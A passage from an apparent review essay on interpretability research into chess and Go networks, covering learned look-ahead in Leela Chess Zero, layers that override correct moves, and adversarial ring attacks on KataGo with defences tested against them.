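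The probes did better on the trained imitation network than on an untrained copy, and they usually worked best on later layers. For the term "atari", this is weak evidence of learning, because the imitation network's input already sorts stones by how many liberties they have. Tomlin and colleagues also don't claim that the networks use the concepts, whereas the Hex study discussed earlier at least tested whether its agent could play in line with the concepts it represented.

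Ladders are a better test of look-ahead. In a ladder, a group in atari keeps escaping by one step and falling back into atari, often all the way across the board, so the winner can depend on a stone far from where the ladder starts. Ladders were the hardest of the four board patterns to predict, but the label marked only moves that would start or continue a ladder, not which player would win it. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) found a very small set of components that cause the Go program Leela Zero to judge ladders as it does.

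In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down a chess network's activations into thousands of features and checked some of them against hand-written rules. One feature responds to squares where the opponent's queen threatens immediate checkmate. Of its activations, 67 per cent matched the rule for such threats, but it was active for only 10 per cent of these threats. Another responds to squares from which an enemy rook or queen could soon give check, and 98.3 per cent of its activations matched the rule. The checkmate feature appears in the network's second layer, so the network probably recognises the threat from the arrangement of the pieces rather than by a long calculation.

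### Look-ahead without a search program

That network belongs to Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a chess program that, like AlphaZero, normally combines a neural network with search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines an earlier Leela network without the search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network, in a single pass through its 15 layers. A similar but slightly smaller network, also playing without search, has reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. The researchers also retrained their network to ignore earlier board positions, which did not make it weaker.

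Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the second move is the opponent's reply and the third is Leela's follow-up. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning first move and a solution at least three moves long. They kept a puzzle only if

- a much smaller network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent
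- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent
- the smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent.

This left about 22,500 puzzles that are hard to solve by rules of thumb but that Leela gets right. The results therefore show what Leela can do in difficult tactical positions, not how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game.

The first experiment used activation patching. Leela has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace the activations for one square at a time. For each puzzle, they made a second board by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose a change that spoiled the winning move for Leela but hardly affected the smaller network's choice. Then they ran Leela on the original board, replacing one square's activations with those from the altered board.

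The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, replacing the activations of the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

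The second experiment traced how information about the third move reaches the first. One attention head in layer 12 often connects the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections (one for each remaining ordered pair of squares) to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. The single connection mattered less in most puzzles, so it can't be the only route.

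Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, Leela might use the rook heads to work out what the rook would attack from its new square. Blocking the information that left this square through the heads for the piece moving there reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking information through the heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect. The piece isn't on that square yet, so this is strong evidence that Leela computes the consequences of a future move.

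The researchers also trained a probe to predict the target square of the third move from that of the first. After layer 12, the probe was 92 per cent accurate on Leela, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy. Training the same probe on the smaller network would provide another useful baseline, because that network has learned chess but can't solve these puzzles.

Together, the experiments show that Leela's internal state contains information about its own later move and that its choice of first move depends on that information. They don't show the exact algorithm Leela uses.

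### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to the seventh move (four moves by Leela and three replies). Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's target square had only a small effect, and a probe predicted the seventh move only slightly better from Leela than from an untrained network.

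How far Leela looks ahead depends on the position. Its fifth move mattered a lot when the opponent had captured the piece that made the third move and Leela then moved to a new square, but very little when Leela moved to the square the opponent had just moved to. The attention head that links the third move to the first can also carry information from the fifth and seventh, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at several depths rather than learning a separate rule for each.

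Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line of play. Of about four million puzzles, 609 met strict conditions, including that Leela was divided between two first moves and that each had a clear continuation. Patching the target square of the first or third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line.

One would expect this if Leela compares the lines, but it would also happen without any comparison. The probabilities of all moves add up to 100 per cent, so anything that weakens one of two leading moves raises the probability of the other. The result still shows that Leela holds information about later moves in both lines. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot settle whether Leela truly plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

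### The opponent's reply

These results concern Leela's own future moves. When Jenner and colleagues patched activations, they found no comparable effect for the target square of the second move, which is the opponent's reply. In 83 per cent of their puzzles, the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, so the first and second moves have the same target square. In the other 17 per cent, the reply's target square was still not especially important. Cruz likewise found no type of puzzle in which a separate target square for the second or fourth move had a significant direct effect.

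Probes could still predict both of the opponent's replies with high accuracy, although the fourth move was harder to predict than Leela's own fifth. Probes on the untrained network also predicted the second move fairly well, so some of that accuracy may come from the board itself. Leela's internal state seems to carry information about the opponent's replies, but the patching experiments don't show that Leela uses it.

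The puzzles may be unsuitable for testing this. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. In the knight sacrifice, for example, if Leela lost the information that a pawn will take the knight, moving the knight to g6 would still look good, because White would seem to keep it.

A better test would use positions where the opponent's reply refutes a tempting move. Suppose Leela could take a pawn with its rook, but the opponent would then trap the rook. If Leela avoids the capture because it represents this reply, removing that representation should make it take the pawn.

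There is also some indirect evidence that networks represent the opponent's reply. The third move in a sequence often works only because of that reply, so a network that computes the third move may have to take the reply into account. But it could also have learned that certain sacrifices and follow-ups go together, without working out what happens in between.

### Right inside, wrong on the board

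In many chess puzzles, a middle layer of Leela's network favours the winning move but the final output favours another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by calculating which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

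Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square was still unusually important, and so was the connection from it to the first move's target. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's last layers increasingly favour moves that protect its king and reduce the opponent's threats. They therefore changed the activations in layer 13 so that Leela would favour threat-reducing moves less. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, far more than would be expected from changes in random directions.

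With the change, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had previously solved in a general collection, so the change must do more than recover answers the network had already found. Making Leela bolder helps with puzzles in general, because their solutions are so often sacrifices. Still, the results support the explanation that a preference for safety overrides some correct solutions. Leela's training doesn't directly explain the mistakes, since the search that provides its training targets would have put 93.1 per cent of its weight on the winning move.

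Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer Leela network. White could give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and another capture 35.8 per cent. They traced the low probability of the checkmate to too much weight on the defensive role of one of White's pawns.

A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a representation is missing. If an agent leaves its king open to attack, it may not have represented the attack, or it may have represented it and given more weight to something else. Telling these apart requires examining the agent's internal state, or at least another of its outputs. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, for example, Leela's estimate of who was winning was more favourable to it after the correct move than after the move it chose.

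### The encircled group

The best-known case of a strong agent failing to respond to a threat comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, although KataGo has many chances to save it.

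The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games in which KataGo's search made 4,096 visits to positions before each move, more than enough to play at a superhuman level. When KataGo made ten million visits, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. A human Go expert on the research team learned the attacker's strategy from game records and used it to win over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

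For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. This estimate often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against one of the retrained networks. But Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, and it began to win again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker that uses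 the ring strategy beat each defence.

| Defence | Search visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on rings, network of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Practice on rings, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Practice on rings, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
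| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker beat the network from the nine-round defence in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network with both convolutional and transformer layers that substantially reduces the original attack's success rate from an average of 70.44 per cent. According to Tseng and colleagues, this hybrid also remains vulnerable to some ring positions.

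### A missing representation or a faulty one?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs learn easily. The way the defences failed supports this. Networks that had learned to handle one kind of ring still lost to attackers that used a ring of a different size or with a different group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, so a network with a general representation of rings should have handled them too.

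But KataGo must represent something about the stones in the ring, because it could hardly estimate a 99 per cent chance of winning without counting them as safe. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for larger groups. If so, KataGo represents the group's safety, but incorrectly. The transformer's failure shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, though a transformer may learn a different faulty method.

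Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differ by a single stone, so that a ring is complete in one and broken in the other. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. KataGo's internal state therefore responds to whether the ring is complete, even though its evaluation of the danger is wrong.

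The two explanations are compatible. KataGo probably lacks a general representation of rings and, partly for that reason, falsely represents the group as safe. The false representation explains its moves better. Leaving the ring undefended would be sensible if the ring were safe, so KataGo's mistake in play matches its false representation, as Harding's third condition requires. The case also differs from Leela's forgotten puzzles, because KataGo's estimate of who is winning is wrong along with its moves, and nothing suggests that it detects the danger and then overrides it.

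A researcher could test this more directly by copying the unusual channels in layer 26 from the position with the broken ring into the one with the complete ring. If KataGo's estimated chance of winning then dropped, these channels would be part of the cause. KataGo's network also predicts which player will own each point of the board. Its predictions for the points in the ring would show whether it rates the stones as safe with high confidence or as uncertain.

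### The best reply and a particular opponent

The best reply to a chess move depends on the position, so a network can work it out without information about its opponent's habits or intentions. In the experiments on Leela, the network received only the current board, so its internal state in a given position would be the same against a world champion as against a beginner. That state can't contain information about a particular opponent beyond what the position reveals.

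The difference matters when an opponent is likely to make mistakes. Suppose a quiet move gives Leela a 55 per cent chance of winning. A trap gives it a 90 per cent chance if the opponent misses the best reply, but only 30 per cent if the opponent finds it. Against a strong player who finds the reply 90 per cent of the time, the trap wins with probability

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36

so the quiet move is better. Against a careless player who finds it only 40 per cent of the time, the trap wins with probability

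0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

and is the better choice. A network that sees only the board has to treat both opponents alike.

The original Leela network also receives earlier positions, so it could in principle tell a careful opponent from a careless one. Jenner and colleagues found that changing these earlier positions usually had little effect on the network's moves but sometimes had a large one, for unclear reasons. A researcher could give the network the same board after careful and after careless play by the opponent, and check whether it sets more traps after careless play.

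KataGo's designers trained its network to predict both its own next move and the opponent's, but they added the opponent prediction only to speed up learning. KataGo doesn't use that prediction when it plays. Its search chooses the opponent's moves with KataGo's own policy, which poorly predicts the moves of an attacker whose play is very different.

The attacker, by contrast, has a model of its particular opponent, because Wang and colleagues built KataGo's network into the attacker's search. Still using this model of KataGo, it won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Having the wrong model may explain part of the drop, but the attacker had also trained only against KataGo.

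Predicting what people will play is a separate task from finding the best move. *Chessformer* (2026) applies one network design to both. One version made Leela considerably stronger, while another predicted human players' moves with 57.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.9 per cent for the previous best system. Even the version that predicts human moves could succeed by learning what people usually do in a position, without inferring any one player's plan.
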